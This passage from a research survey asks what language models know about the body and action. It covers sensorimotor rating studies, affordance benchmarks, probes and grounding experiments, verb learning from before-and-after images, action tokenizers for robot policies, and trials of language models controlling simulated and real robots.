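A further analysis combined all the ratings of each kind to arrange words by similarity, with "pasta" close to "noodles" and far from "roses", and compared the models' arrangement with people's. Both Google's and OpenAI's models matched people much less well on movement than on the features with no direct tie to the body. OpenAI's models did almost as well on the senses as on those features, but Google's did about as badly on the senses as on movement.

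Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movements than about sights and sounds, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Ratings can't distinguish between these explanations because both predict the same low scores. If the first is right, the gap comes from the data, and fuller descriptions of movement could reduce it.

Training on images seemed to help on scales related to vision. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision in people's own ratings, and the strength of this relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in its gains. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for 26%. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than images, and the researchers call this part of the work a pilot. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text, did about as well as GPT-4, so training on images can't be the only way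 to reach that level.

Newer models' ratings are closer to people's. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better. The researchers then gave the models 293 abstract nouns and asked them to list the properties or situations that came to mind, as people had done in an earlier experiment. A program sorted the answers into kinds, such as sensory and motor experience, emotion, and associations with other words. The best correlation on this task was 0.37, against a human ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models did no better. The models listed more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. They mentioned sensory and motor experience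 about as often as people did, but for different nouns.

These nouns were abstract ones like "justice", so the result may not carry over to objects like a drawer. It does show that a model can answer sensibly when asked about a feature and still fail to mention it unasked. A person directing a robot seldom lists every fact that matters, so the model often needs to bring up relevant facts without being asked.

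A low score on a rating task can also reflect difficulty with the task rather than missing knowledge. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings. The match between its arrangement of English words and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724, although the model had gained no experience of what the words describe. Training on Dutch ratings that covered only the senses also improved its match with people on movement in English, from 0.105 to 0.345. Some of the knowledge about movement was therefore probably in the model already, though the overlap between people's sensory and motor ratings may also have contributed. The gains were much smaller when the extra training used questions and answers, so part of what the model learned from the ratings was evidently how to do the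 rating task.

Single words are a limited test of what models know about action, because the same word can have different meanings, as in "open a drawer" and "open to suggestions". *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* collects people's ratings of the bodily associations of ambiguous words in sentences. GPT-4's ratings reproduced the main pattern in people's ratings, which is that a word's associations differ more between contexts when its meaning changes.

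### What people know without a sense

The rating studies treat human agreement as the standard, which raises the question of how much people's own knowledge depends on the senses. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, describes a 2021 experiment by Judy Kim and colleagues with blind and sighted people. Sighted people agreed with one another more than blind people did about the common colour of an object, but the groups did equally well at judging how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour. Both knew that two bananas or two fire engines are more likely to match than two books. Some blind participants thought that polar bears were black, and explained that this would help the bears absorb heat.

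A learner can therefore get a visual fact wrong and still understand what colour is for and why it varies. A test that asked only for the polar bear's colour would miss that understanding. The researchers think blind people reach it by fitting what they hear into theories of cause and effect, and they doubted that the text-analysis programs of the time did the same. So a low score for vision in Xu and colleagues' study is weak evidence about whether a model understands objects.

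Movement is harder to study in this way, since almost everyone has moved. Trott reviews several attempts in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*. In a 2003 study, patients whose brain damage affected movement made more errors with action verbs when deciding whether strings of letters were words. Patients with damage to visual areas had trouble with nouns for visible things instead. In a 2013 experiment, tapping their hands rhythmically made people worse at remembering words for arm actions, and tapping their feet made them worse at remembering words for leg actions. The brain's systems for movement seem to help people process action words. But these tasks involve recognising or remembering a word such as "kick", so they don't show that someone with damaged motor areas has forgotten what kicking does to a ball.

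### Which actions are possible

A question about an object's affordances is harder to answer by repeating common descriptions if the use is unusual enough. In 2000, Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson wrote 18 short scenarios on this principle. In one, Erik has been wading in a lake and dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or his towel, depending on the version. People see at once that a shirt would work and glasses would not. Glenberg and Robertson chose the objects so that an early statistical model of word use rated "shirt" and "glasses" as equally unrelated to the rest of the story, and the model therefore couldn't distinguish the sensible version from the absurd one.

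In *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with three neural language models. They measured surprisal, the loss −log p for a single word, which is higher the less the model expects that word. BERT and RoBERTa showed no reliable difference between possible and impossible uses, but GPT-3's surprisal was higher for impossible ones. The researchers also asked 123 people to rate how sensible each story was. GPT-3's surprisal accounted for only about a third of the effect on these ratings of whether the use was possible.

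*The Conversation's It takes a body to understand the world* attributes such failures to the models' lack of a body. On this view, people can tell that a paper sandwich wrapper would cover someone's hair because they have hands that fold paper and heads of about the right size. That may be how people know it, but a model can learn it from text once someone has written it down. Even in 2022, the largest of the three models did better than the others. Later tests have therefore had to make the answers harder to look up.

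In *AFFORDANCE20Q*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide an object from the model. The model is given eight possible affordances, such as "pierce through" or "hang from above", only one of which is correct. It can ask up to twenty yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface before it has to choose one. The best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), succeeded in 45.9% of games, while people succeeded in 64.2% of a sample of the games. A program that asked the same twenty questions every time succeeded in 24.8%, and most of the smaller models did about as well.

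When the researchers named the object in 295 of these games, the models chose correctly 55% to 76% of the time. Much of what models know about affordances therefore seems to be tied to the names of objects. The models did fairly well when a single property determined the answer, as when a transparent object lets light through. But they chose correctly in only 3.8% of games where the answer was that the object sinks in water. Whether an object sinks depends on its material, whether it is hollow and whether the material soaks up water.

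The game also tests how well players ask questions, and the models did this poorly. After about the fifth turn, their questions did little to narrow the choice. In one game, where the hidden object was a knife, a model had already learned enough to choose "pierce through" but kept asking questions until its turns ran out. A lack of knowledge about objects therefore can't explain all of the nearly 20-point gap between the best model and people.

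Jiang and colleagues then gave the models written rules that connect physical properties with affordances. The models with 8 to 14 billion parameters all improved, by 4 to 15 points. Every model improved on the questions where a rule covered the right answer, by about 18 points on average, so at least some of the knowledge the models lacked can be put into words. When no rule covered the right answer, the rules for the wrong answers misled the models, and several of the strongest models scored lower overall than they had without the rules.

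Other tests show the model a picture. In *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Pro answered 18% of questions with an exact match, compared with 81% to 85% for people. *PAC Bench* (2025) found that models could often name one thing a person or robot could do with an object but almost never the full set. These scores are low even though the models had learned from images as well as text, but they depend heavily on what the test counts as a correct answer.

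In a small study, *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*, Sattigeri (2026) asked eight models that take images which motion a robot should apply to each of 19 objects with moving parts, such as doors and lids. "Push" was the right answer for eight of the objects, but the models chose it only once in 64 chances. When Sattigeri asked the same models to describe the part in ordinary prose, they wrote about pressing it for six to eight of those eight objects. The models had the knowledge but didn't show it when choosing from a list of labels. Sattigeri also reports that one of the study's scoring rules gave 0.929 to a baseline that always returned the same answer, and that a labelling rule was wrong for four of the 19 objects.

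### A car that has to come too

A model can know a fact about an action and still fail to use it, even in a one-line question. In early 2026, researchers began asking models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times and got no correct answers. Telling the model to set out the situation and the task before answering raised the success rate to 85%. Giving it details about the car and where it was parked raised the rate to only 30%. The model needed no new fact to get the answer right, so it already knew that washing a car requires the car.

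*The Model Says Walk (2026)* measures this error more exactly by varying the distance and recording how strongly seven openly available models preferred walking. It does the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. In both cases the preference for walking fell along a similar S-shaped curve as the distance grew. The curve for the car wash was lower by a roughly constant amount, so the need to bring the car did reduce the preference for walking. But a model that treated the car as a requirement would have preferred driving at every distance, and six of the seven models still preferred walking at 100 metres in all six wordings of the question. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash? (2026)* calls this salience bias, because the stated distance outweighs the unstated requirement.

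In planning terms, the car's presence is a precondition, but the models treated it as one consideration among several. Reporting bias may partly explain this, since people who write about short trips don't need to add that a car wash needs a car. Newer models may well answer this question correctly, if only because so many people have now written about it. Testing whether the weakness remains therefore requires a new example.

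### Reading a board from a list of moves

Sattigeri's models and the car-wash models seem to have had information that their first answers didn't reflect. To check for such information more directly, researchers can examine the network. At each layer, a language model holds a list of numbers, h, for every token. A linear probe is a small separate model that tries to read a fact from this list. For each possible answer c, it calculates a weighted sum:

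score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

The probe then picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights w_c and b_c on examples where they already know the fact, leave the network unchanged, and test the probe on new examples. Because a linear probe can only weigh and add, its success means the list holds the information in a fairly simple form.

The best-known example uses the board game Othello, in which a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. In 2023 they reported that a probe could recover which discs lay on which squares, though the probe had to be nonlinear. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a linear probe could do this if it classed each disc as the current player's or the opponent's,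 instead of as black or white. A probe can evidently fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong categories, even when the network represents the information.

A probe can also succeed by reading information that the network never uses. To rule this out, researchers change h so that the probe reads one disc as belonging to the other player, then let the network continue and check its next prediction. In the Othello networks, the predicted moves shifted to ones that would be legal on the altered board, so the networks were using the stored board to predict moves.

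These experiments refute the general claim that a network trained to predict sequences can learn only which symbols follow which. They are less informative about whether models trained on ordinary text track everyday objects, such as a kitchen drawer. A list of Othello moves determines the position of every disc, and a model that loses track of one disc will soon predict an illegal move. A story set in a kitchen may never mention whether the drawer is shut, and often nothing else in the story depends on it. Tracking the drawer therefore improves prediction less, and the text provides less evidence of whether it is shut.

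Chlapanis and colleagues looked for features related to the body inside two ordinary language models from Google's Gemma 3 family. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features that people can try to interpret. For most of the human rating scales, they found a feature whose strength correlated with people's ratings, typically at 0.6 to 0.8. Some features followed people's ratings of the senses more closely than the model's own answers did. When the researchers set the feature for movement to a high value, the smaller model listed 4.7% more sensory and motor properties. The effect is small, and some of the features also responded to words outside their category. Such features may track how people write about the body without representing how an arm moves.

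### Linking words to a described scene

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, tracked how a connection between words and their surroundings formed during training. They started from transcripts of adults talking with small children, which include notes on what is happening, such as that a child takes a book from its mother. The researchers gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for its use in the notes and one for its use in speech. The two tokens for "book" were as different as the tokens for "book" and "horse", so the network had to learn any link between them.

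The test measures whether the scene makes the right word easier to predict. Suppose the note says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers recorded the network's surprisal at "book" as the next spoken word. They then replaced the book in the note with a toy and measured the surprisal at "book" again. The difference, averaged over ten sentence frames and 99 wrong objects for each of 100 nouns, is the grounding information gain:

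G = average of [surprisal with the wrong object − surprisal with the right object]

A positive value means that the network uses the scene to predict speech.

The gain grew steadily during training in transformers, the design behind most current language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer alternative. It hardly grew in LSTMs, an older design. The researchers attribute this to the fact that LSTMs can't look up earlier material by its content. They also checked whether the network had only learned which pairs of tokens often appear close together. Early in training, the gain was largest for the pairs that appeared together most often. Later this relation weakened while the gain kept rising, so frequent pairing can't fully explain it.

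The mechanism lies mainly in the middle layers. A transformer's attention heads fetch information from earlier tokens. Some of them, which Wu, Ma and colleagues call aggregate heads, carry information from the object in the note to the position where the network predicts the spoken word. When the researchers set the output of these heads to zero, average surprisal rose from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads barely changed it (4.76). This is an intervention like the one in Othello, and it shows that the network relies on the aggregate heads when it predicts the word.

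The result may not count as "grounding". A person wrote the notes in words after watching the child, so the network has linked one set of symbols with another, which Harnad's dictionary reader could also do. Wu, Ma and colleagues accept that this part of the work can be seen as a study of how symbols connect with one another.

They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs in place of notes. A vision model trained on images without captions turned each photograph into lists of numbers, and the language network learned to predict dialogue about it. The gain appeared again but was smaller. Switching off the aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. This version meets the objection about notes because the network connects a word with something a camera recorded, but the network is no longer trained only on text. All the test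 words in the version with transcripts were nouns, and linking "box" to a box in the scene doesn't show that the network knows what opening the box would do.

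## Experiments that add action or its effects to training

A single picture can often show what a noun such as "box" refers to. Verbs are harder to show this way, because a photograph of an open drawer doesn't show whether anyone has just opened it. Three studies from 2026 examine how a network's understanding of action words depends on whether it learns from pictures of an action's effects, recorded movements, or demonstrations in place of ordinary text.

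### Result verbs and manner verbs

Linguists sort many action verbs into result verbs, which name the change an action brings about ("open", "clean", "fill"), and manner verbs, which name how someone performs the action ("wipe", "sweep", "shake"). *Lexicalized Manner and Result Are in Complementary Distribution* (Levin and Rappaport Hovav, 2008) illustrates the difference with examples. Someone can wipe a table and leave it sticky, so "wipe" doesn't guarantee a result, while "clean" doesn't specify a manner, because soaking a dress and pouring bleach over it are both ways to clean it. More exactly, a result verb describes change along a scale, such as temperature for "warm". A manner verb such as "waltz" describes many changes at once, which don't amount to more or less of any single quantity.

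Levin and Rappaport Hovav also argue that no verb specifies both manner and result in the same use. "Cut" seems to be a counterexample, since people generally cut things with a blade and leave them divided. Levin and Rappaport Hovav reply that a person can cut an orange by dropping it onto a knife, so "cut" specifies only the result there, and that it specifies only the manner in "cut *at* the rope", which means handling a blade in a certain way and may leave the rope whole. *Verb Meaning and Context* rejects this account and argues that a verb can specify both in all its uses, with context making one more prominent. The dispute affects experiments because researchers usually sort verbs with a fixed list. "Clean" can mean making something clean or just doing housework, so a list that gives it one label will sometimes be wrong.

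Given this distinction, learning from pictures taken before and after an action should help a model more with "open" than with "wipe", because the pictures show the action's result but not the movement in between.

### Predicting what an action changes

Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, put this prediction to the test. Each of their training examples has three parts: a picture of a scene before an action, a short description of the action, and a picture of the scene afterwards. Their network started from a vision model that had learned to predict patches of photographs and knew no words, so it had to learn its whole vocabulary from these examples. They arranged the parts in different orders to create different tasks:

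- In captioning, the network receives both pictures and predicts the words.
- In forward prediction, it receives the earlier picture and the words, and predicts the later picture.
- In backward prediction, it receives the later picture and the words, and predicts the earlier picture.

For words, the loss is the usual one for next-token prediction. For pictures, the network outputs a list of numbers for the next patch, and the loss is

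−log [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)]

where sᵢⱼ measures how similar the prediction for patch i is to the real patch j. The loss is low when the prediction resembles the right patch more than it resembles the others in the same batch. To test the network, the researchers gave it both pictures and the beginning of the description, then measured the surprisal of the next word in bits. Each extra bit means that the network gave the right word half the probability.

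Most of the evidence comes from 488,703 artificial examples. One AI model proposed actions based on a photograph, another edited the photograph to show each outcome, and a third removed inconsistent examples. Some test items combined a verb and an object that had each appeared in training, but never together. For these new combinations, the verb's average surprisal depended on how the researchers divided the training between the tasks.

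| Division of training | Verb surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|
| All captioning | 8.53 |
| Half captioning, half forward prediction | 8.41 |
| Half captioning, half backward prediction | 8.15 |
| Half captioning, a quarter each of forward and backward prediction | 8.05 |
| A third of each | 8.61 |

The best mixture lowered surprisal by 0.48 bits compared with captioning alone, raising the typical probability of the right verb from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 265. This is still low enough that the network was poor at naming actions. Some of the remaining surprisal is unavoidable, because several verbs often fit the same pair of pictures.

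The mixture with only a third captioning did slightly worse than captioning alone. Ma and colleagues conclude that predicting pictures helps only if the network is also trained enough on naming actions. But whether this holds depends on how the loss compares pictures. With a simpler measure of picture similarity, the one-third mixture lowered verb surprisal from 8.59 to 8.16 bits, while the mixture that had done best before lowered it only to 8.57.

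Ma and colleagues also report that picture prediction helps with verbs more than with nouns. This is clearest in the speed of learning. With backward prediction added, verb surprisal fell halfway in about 340 training steps instead of about 500. For nouns, the largest improvement was from about 490 steps to 440. The final scores are less consistent. When the loss counted only the part of each example that the network had to supply, the balanced mixture lowered surprisal for familiar combinations by 0.43 bits for verbs and 0.03 for nouns. For new combinations, it lowered surprisal more for nouns, by 0.50 bits compared with 0.25 for verbs.

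Result verbs and manner verbs show a similar pattern. The balanced mixture reduced the training time needed for result verbs by about 28%, but for manner verbs by only about 5%. By the end of training, the gains were almost equal, at 0.63 bits for result verbs and 0.58 for manner verbs. A separate experiment used the first and last frames of real video clips, many of which show people cooking or assembling things. The surprisal of result verbs fell from 3.94 to 3.66 bits, nearly twice the fall for manner verbs (3.30 to 3.15), though nouns gained about as much as the verbs beside them. The evidence therefore supports an advantage for result verbs, but not a sharp divide between the two groups. Manner verbs may gain because many of the actions they describe usually leave a visible result, as when wiping leaves a table clean. The comparison is also blurred because the researchers classed "clean"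 and "cut" as result verbs in every context.

To check whether extra practice with pictures would help regardless of the accompanying words, Ma and colleagues trained copies of the network on picture-prediction examples that paired each outcome with the wrong action. They then tested both versions by swapping the later picture for the outcome of a different action. In every matched comparison, the swap raised the surprisal of the original word more in the networks trained on correct pairs. Correct pairing therefore matters, but the size of its benefit is harder to judge, because the wrong pairs may have made the copies worse rather than just failing to help them.

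Another check raises doubts about whether the network learned to recognise a change. For networks trained with captioning and backward prediction, replacing the later picture with an unrelated one raised verb surprisal by 3.85 bits on new combinations, but replacing the earlier picture raised it by only 0.20. These networks named an action mostly from how the scene ended up, so they could output "open" for a drawer that had been open all along. Networks trained with forward prediction relied on both pictures equally (1.62 bits each).

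The loss probably explains part of this. By default, it also counts the words in the picture-prediction examples, so backward prediction includes practice in naming an action from the later picture alone. When those words were excluded from the loss, forward and backward prediction helped about equally, with verb surprisals of 8.36 and 8.31 bits, compared with 8.58 for captioning alone. A more cautious estimate is therefore that predicting effects lowers verb surprisal by about a quarter of a bit for new combinations.

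### What a recorded movement adds

The "action" in each of Ma and colleagues' examples was a phrase, so their network never received a movement. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) measured how much movements reveal about verbs. They used BridgeV2, a set of recordings in which people steered a real robot arm through tabletop tasks and described each task in their own words. The analysis covers 27,271 episodes and 17 verbs.

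Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which some evidence reduces uncertainty about the verb:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Y is the verb and X is the evidence. H(Y) is the average surprisal of the verb to someone who knows only how common each verb is. It is 2.717 bits, lower than the roughly 4.1 bits it would be if all 17 verbs were equally common, because "move" and "put" account for 65% of the episodes. H(Y | X) is the average surprisal that remains after seeing the evidence. Li and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier to predict the verb and measuring its average surprisal on episodes not used in training.

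The classifier received the robot's commands, the first and last camera images, or both. As in CALVIN, each command consists of seven numbers.

| Evidence | Information about the verb (bits) |
|---|---|
| Movement | 1.260 |
| First and last images | 1.483 |
| Both | 1.542 |

Movement therefore adds 0.059 bits to the information in the images, and the images add 0.282 bits to the information in the movement. The other 1.201 bits are available from either source. A second statistical method gave a similar result, with about 70% of the explained variation shared.

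Movement's separate contribution is small, and about two-thirds of it comes from "move" and "put". Adding movement to the images brought no improvement for "open" and "fold", as one would expect for result verbs. But it brought none for "sweep" either, which is a standard example of a manner verb. This is probably because the images show a whole scene, which can reveal the verb even when the verb's meaning concerns movement. If the robot sweeps things into piles and does little else with them, a picture of a pile is enough to guess "sweep".

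The 0.059 bits therefore measure how much movement helps in guessing which of 17 labels a person chose, not how much of the meaning of "sweep" lies in the motion or how much a robot needs to know about motion to sweep. About 1.2 bits of uncertainty remained even with both kinds of evidence, probably in part because people describe the same act as moving, putting or placing something.

### How tokens lose the verb

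Many robot policies that grew out of language models output movements as tokens, so that they can predict an action in the same way as a word. A tokenizer has to convert the robot's commands into a limited vocabulary and back again. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ActionPiece*, describe the main designs:

- Binning divides the range of each number into slots, often 256, and gives every number its own token.
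- FAST describes a stretch of movement by its frequencies, rounds them, and merges common sequences into single tokens.
- A learned codebook uses one network to convert a stretch of movement into entries from a fixed list, and another to convert the entries back into movement.

The designs differ greatly in how far they compress actions. Binning assigns each of the seven numbers at each moment to one of 256 slots, which takes 8 bits per number, or 56 bits per moment. The codebook that Li and colleagues used for their robot policies covers eight moments with seven entries, each from a list of 256, so it uses 56 bits for all eight moments, or 7 bits per moment.

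Engineers usually judge a tokenizer by its reconstruction error, the numerical difference between the original movement and the restored one. Li and colleagues instead repeated their verb test with tokens in place of the original numbers. All three tokenizer designs preserved less than the 1.26 bits available from the raw movement, and they generally preserved less as compression increased.

A simple equation from Lian and colleagues shows how small errors can remove an important difference. If x₁ and x₂ are the same measurement in two demonstrations and e₁ and e₂ are the reconstruction errors, the difference between the restored movements is

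(x₂ − x₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

Suppose one demonstrator lowers the hand by 10 millimetres and another lowers it by 12 because the second object is flatter. If converting tokens back into movements introduces errors of +1.5 and −1.5 millimetres, the movements become 11.5 and 10.5 millimetres. Each error is small, but the robot reaches lower for the taller object, even if its policy predicts every token correctly.

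Missing information explains only part of the measured loss. Binning with 256 slots preserves each number quite precisely, yet the classifier's score fell from 53.0 to 43.1 on a scale that weights rare and common verbs equally. The classifier has to learn that slot 101 is next to slot 102, which is obvious from the raw numbers. This may harm a robot policy nearly as much as losing information would, since the policy also has to learn what each token means.

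Li and colleagues' remedy is a tokenizer called SALT, which adds language to the training of a learned codebook. Its loss is

L = L_recon + L_VQ + λL_align

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps the network's outputs close to the codebook entries. The third, weighted by λ, is the error a pretrained vision-language model makes when it predicts an episode's instruction from all of the episode's codes. The vision-language model stays fixed, so training can reduce this error only by making the codes more informative about the instruction. Once the tokenizer is ready, the researchers discard the vision-language model and train the robot policy as usual.

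Some of the codes specialise in particular actions. For one code, 98% of uses came from episodes of flipping something. Another stood mostly for turning, and also covered an episode labelled "lever vertical to front", which describes a turn without using the word. The classifier was about as accurate overall with SALT's tokens (58.7%) as with the raw movements (58.0%). On the score that weights all verbs equally, SALT's tokens reached only 39.1, compared with 37.3 for the ordinary codebook and 53.0 for the raw movements. SALT's tokens therefore keep much less information about rare verbs than the raw movements do.

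Its effect on the robot's performance was much larger. Li and colleagues trained the same small policy with three tokenizers and gave each version 96 attempts at simulated tasks. The policy with SALT succeeded in 71.9% of them, compared with 42.7% for the ordinary codebook and 31.2% for FAST. SALT differs from the ordinary codebook only in the language term, and its reconstruction error was slightly higher, so more accurate reconstruction can't explain the gain.

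Better knowledge of verbs may not explain it either. The four tasks were to put a spoon on a towel, put a carrot on a plate, stack one block on another and put an aubergine in a basket. None required the robot to distinguish flipping from turning, or pushing from lifting. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how the more meaningful codes improve control. The language term may simply have made the tokens easier to predict by grouping similar movements.

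*ActionPiece* gives some support to that explanation. Lian and colleagues trained a tokenizer without any language, by requiring physically similar movements to receive more similar codes than dissimilar ones. A policy using this tokenizer also scored 71.9% on SimplerEnv, the set of simulated tasks that Li and colleagues used. The scores match partly by coincidence, because Lian and colleagues' policy uses a language model about eight times as large as Li and colleagues' does. The result still shows that a tokenizer can support this level of performance without learning from instructions, but a fair comparison would put both tokenizers into the same policy.

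*X-Tokenizer* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested movement codes on real robots. It trained the codes to match the features of a vision-language model, to be predictable from neighbouring codes, and to help predict the next camera image. Across seven tabletop tasks, with ten attempts at each, the robot completed on average 77.4% of the steps with these codes, 73.0% with FAST, and 69.1% with a codebook trained only for reconstruction. That last codebook did worst even though it restored movements with about half the error. The advantage is much smaller than SALT's, and it arises differently, because *X-Tokenizer* uses the codes only during training and lets a separate part of the policy produce the final movements. Both studies suggest that how accurately codes restore movements is a poor guide to whether they will help a robot learn.

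### An agent that learned its instructions by acting

SALT gets its knowledge of language from a model already trained on a large amount of text. Milano and Nolfi instead used the grid-world agent that learned 108 instructions only by imitating demonstrations. After training, it succeeded in about 85% of tasks that involved approaching or picking up an object, and in up to 95% of those that involved moving away from one. The overlap between its fifteen nearest neighbours for each instruction and those of LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek was 0.70 to 0.73.

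Every instruction has 107 possible neighbours, so two random sets of fifteen would overlap by 15/107, or about 0.14, on average. The observed overlap is far higher, which Milano and Nolfi confirmed by shuffling the sentences a thousand times. But shuffling also breaks up the shared wording, so it can't show whether the overlap comes from shared meaning or only from shared wording.

The structure of the instructions shows how much agreement wording alone could produce. Each instruction combines one of six phrases, one of six colours and one of three objects. Five others therefore differ from it only in phrase, five only in colour and two only in object, which makes twelve that match it in two of the three parts. Suppose two models capture nothing about meaning and rank those twelve first, each in its own order. Their sets of fifteen will share all twelve, and the remaining three places add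 very little, so the overlap will be about 0.8. The same reasoning gives a baseline for shorter lists.

| Neighbours compared | Chance | Shared wording alone | Agent and LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The agent and LLaMA agree less than two models that only matched words would, whatever the length of the list. Shared wording could therefore account for all of the overlap. It may not be the cause, since the models evidently don't treat all three parts of an instruction equally, and some of their agreement could still reflect meaning. A better test would be whether both models place "go to the red ball" closer to "move towards the red ball" than to "avoid the red ball". Both alternatives share the words "the red ball" with the original instruction, but only "move towards" calls for the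 same behaviour.

The overlap with BERT, about 0.35, may also be low because Milano and Nolfi represented sentences differently for that model. For LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek, they averaged the vectors of a sentence's tokens, which tends to make sentences with the same words look similar. For BERT, they used the vector of a single special token. The difference in overlap may therefore reflect the method as much as what the models had learned.

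*The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) gives more direct evidence that text can teach something about verbs. It reports experiments with language models trained on altered text. The models' representations of verbs depended heavily on grammar, whereas changing which words occurred together harmed their representations of nouns more than distorting the grammar did. This supports syntactic bootstrapping, a theory from research on children that learners infer part of a verb's meaning from the sentences it fits into. For example, a verb that takes a giver, an object and a receiver probably describes a transfer.

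Text can therefore supply at least part of how action words relate to one another, and demonstrations must mostly add something else. The comparison with Milano and Nolfi's agent covered only its summary of the instruction, before the network combined that summary with the camera image. A text-trained model has no counterpart to the later layers, which select a movement for a particular ball in a particular place.

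We can roughly estimate how much those later layers have to supply from Li and colleagues' figures. Identifying one of their 17 verbs takes 2.7 bits on average. A typical episode lasts about 37 moments, so even SALT's compressed code for the whole movement takes about 260 bits. Some of those bits are redundant, and some depend on where the object is, which the robot can see. But a sentence containing "open", or a pair of pictures showing a drawer shut and then open, leaves most of the movement unspecified. Many different pulls produce the same open drawer, and a robot has to choose one that its own arm can make.

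## Language models put in control of robots

Engineers who connect a language model to a robot decide how much of a movement, such as pulling open a drawer, the model has to work out. The model may have to output the force at every joint, or only the name of a skill that other software performs. A success rate means little unless the reader knows which of these the model had to do.

### Five ways to connect a model to a robot

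| What the model outputs | For "open the drawer" | What does the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Motor commands | A torque (twisting force) for every joint, many times a second | Nothing |
| Hand movements | Move the hand 4 cm towards the handle, then close the gripper | A calculation that finds suitable joint angles |
| Controller code | A program that reads the sensors and moves the arm | The computer that runs the program |
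| Skill names | "Open drawer", with the handle marked in the camera image | A ready-made skill |
| Supervision | Accept, edit or replace a proposed movement | A trained robot policy, often a VLA |

Engineers call the calculation behind hand movements inverse kinematics. It uses only the geometry of the arm, so it contributes no knowledge of drawers.

Calling a drawer-opening skill requires knowing that the drawer must be open before the robot can reach inside, but not how hard to pull. Setting torques directly requires knowing both, and the model must also react many times a second. If the model instead writes a controller, the finished program does the reacting, but the model must anticipate the situations the program will encounter.

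The best-known early system worked with skill names. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, recounts how Google researchers released SayCan in April 2022. Its language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like getting a rag and going to the spill. To choose each step, SayCan multiplied two estimates:

score(skill) = p(skill is a useful next step) × p(skill would succeed now)

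SayCan took its knowledge of purposes from a language model trained on text, and its knowledge of what was possible from separate networks that had learned from robot experience. These networks estimated affordances, or how feasible each action was in the robot's current situation. The estimate for "pick up the rag" is low when there is no rag within reach. According to Williams, producing the movements themselves was the bigger obstacle, and Google's researchers worked on that the next year with a vision-language-action model (VLA).

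Language models also had trouble with planning. Butter-Bench (2025) tested it separately, on a wheeled robot that had to help deliver butter in an office. The best language models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had the most trouble with multi-step spatial planning and social understanding.

### Anthropic's trials of July 2026

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) compared these arrangements using twelve models, half of them Anthropic's own and the rest from OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba. The simulated tasks included balancing a pole and controlling a Unitree Go2 (a four-legged robot with 12 joints), a Unitree G1 (a humanoid with 29 joints) and a Franka Panda arm. The researchers also tested a real Go2 in their office.

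Programs that balance a pole are common in training data, so Berman and colleagues added a pinball-like game that none of the models had seen before. On their first attempts at both tasks, newer Claude models mostly did no better than older ones. The newer models outperformed the older ones on later attempts, after seeing what had gone wrong.

Legged robots were much harder to control. When models wrote a controller in Python, the strongest kept the Go2 balanced for almost two seconds, which was about as long as the test required. When Claude Opus 4.6 set the motor commands itself, it could keep the robot balanced but couldn't make it stand up. No model ever got the humanoid to stand up from the floor.

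The arm tests used LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The model sent the same sort of seven-number hand commands that robot policies produce. After each movement it received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but never the coordinates of an object. Each model made 200 attempts. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 11 of them (5.5%), and several models completed none. Newer models got further before failing. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach, touch and grasp the right object, but the success rate counts only completed tasks.

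Berman and colleagues then paired each model with MolmoAct, a VLA that proposed every movement. The language model could accept the proposal, edit it or replace it. On these familiar tasks, every language model did far better with MolmoAct than alone, but worse than MolmoAct did without a supervisor. Mythos Preview's interventions lowered performance more than those of Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, because it too often overrode proposals that would have worked.

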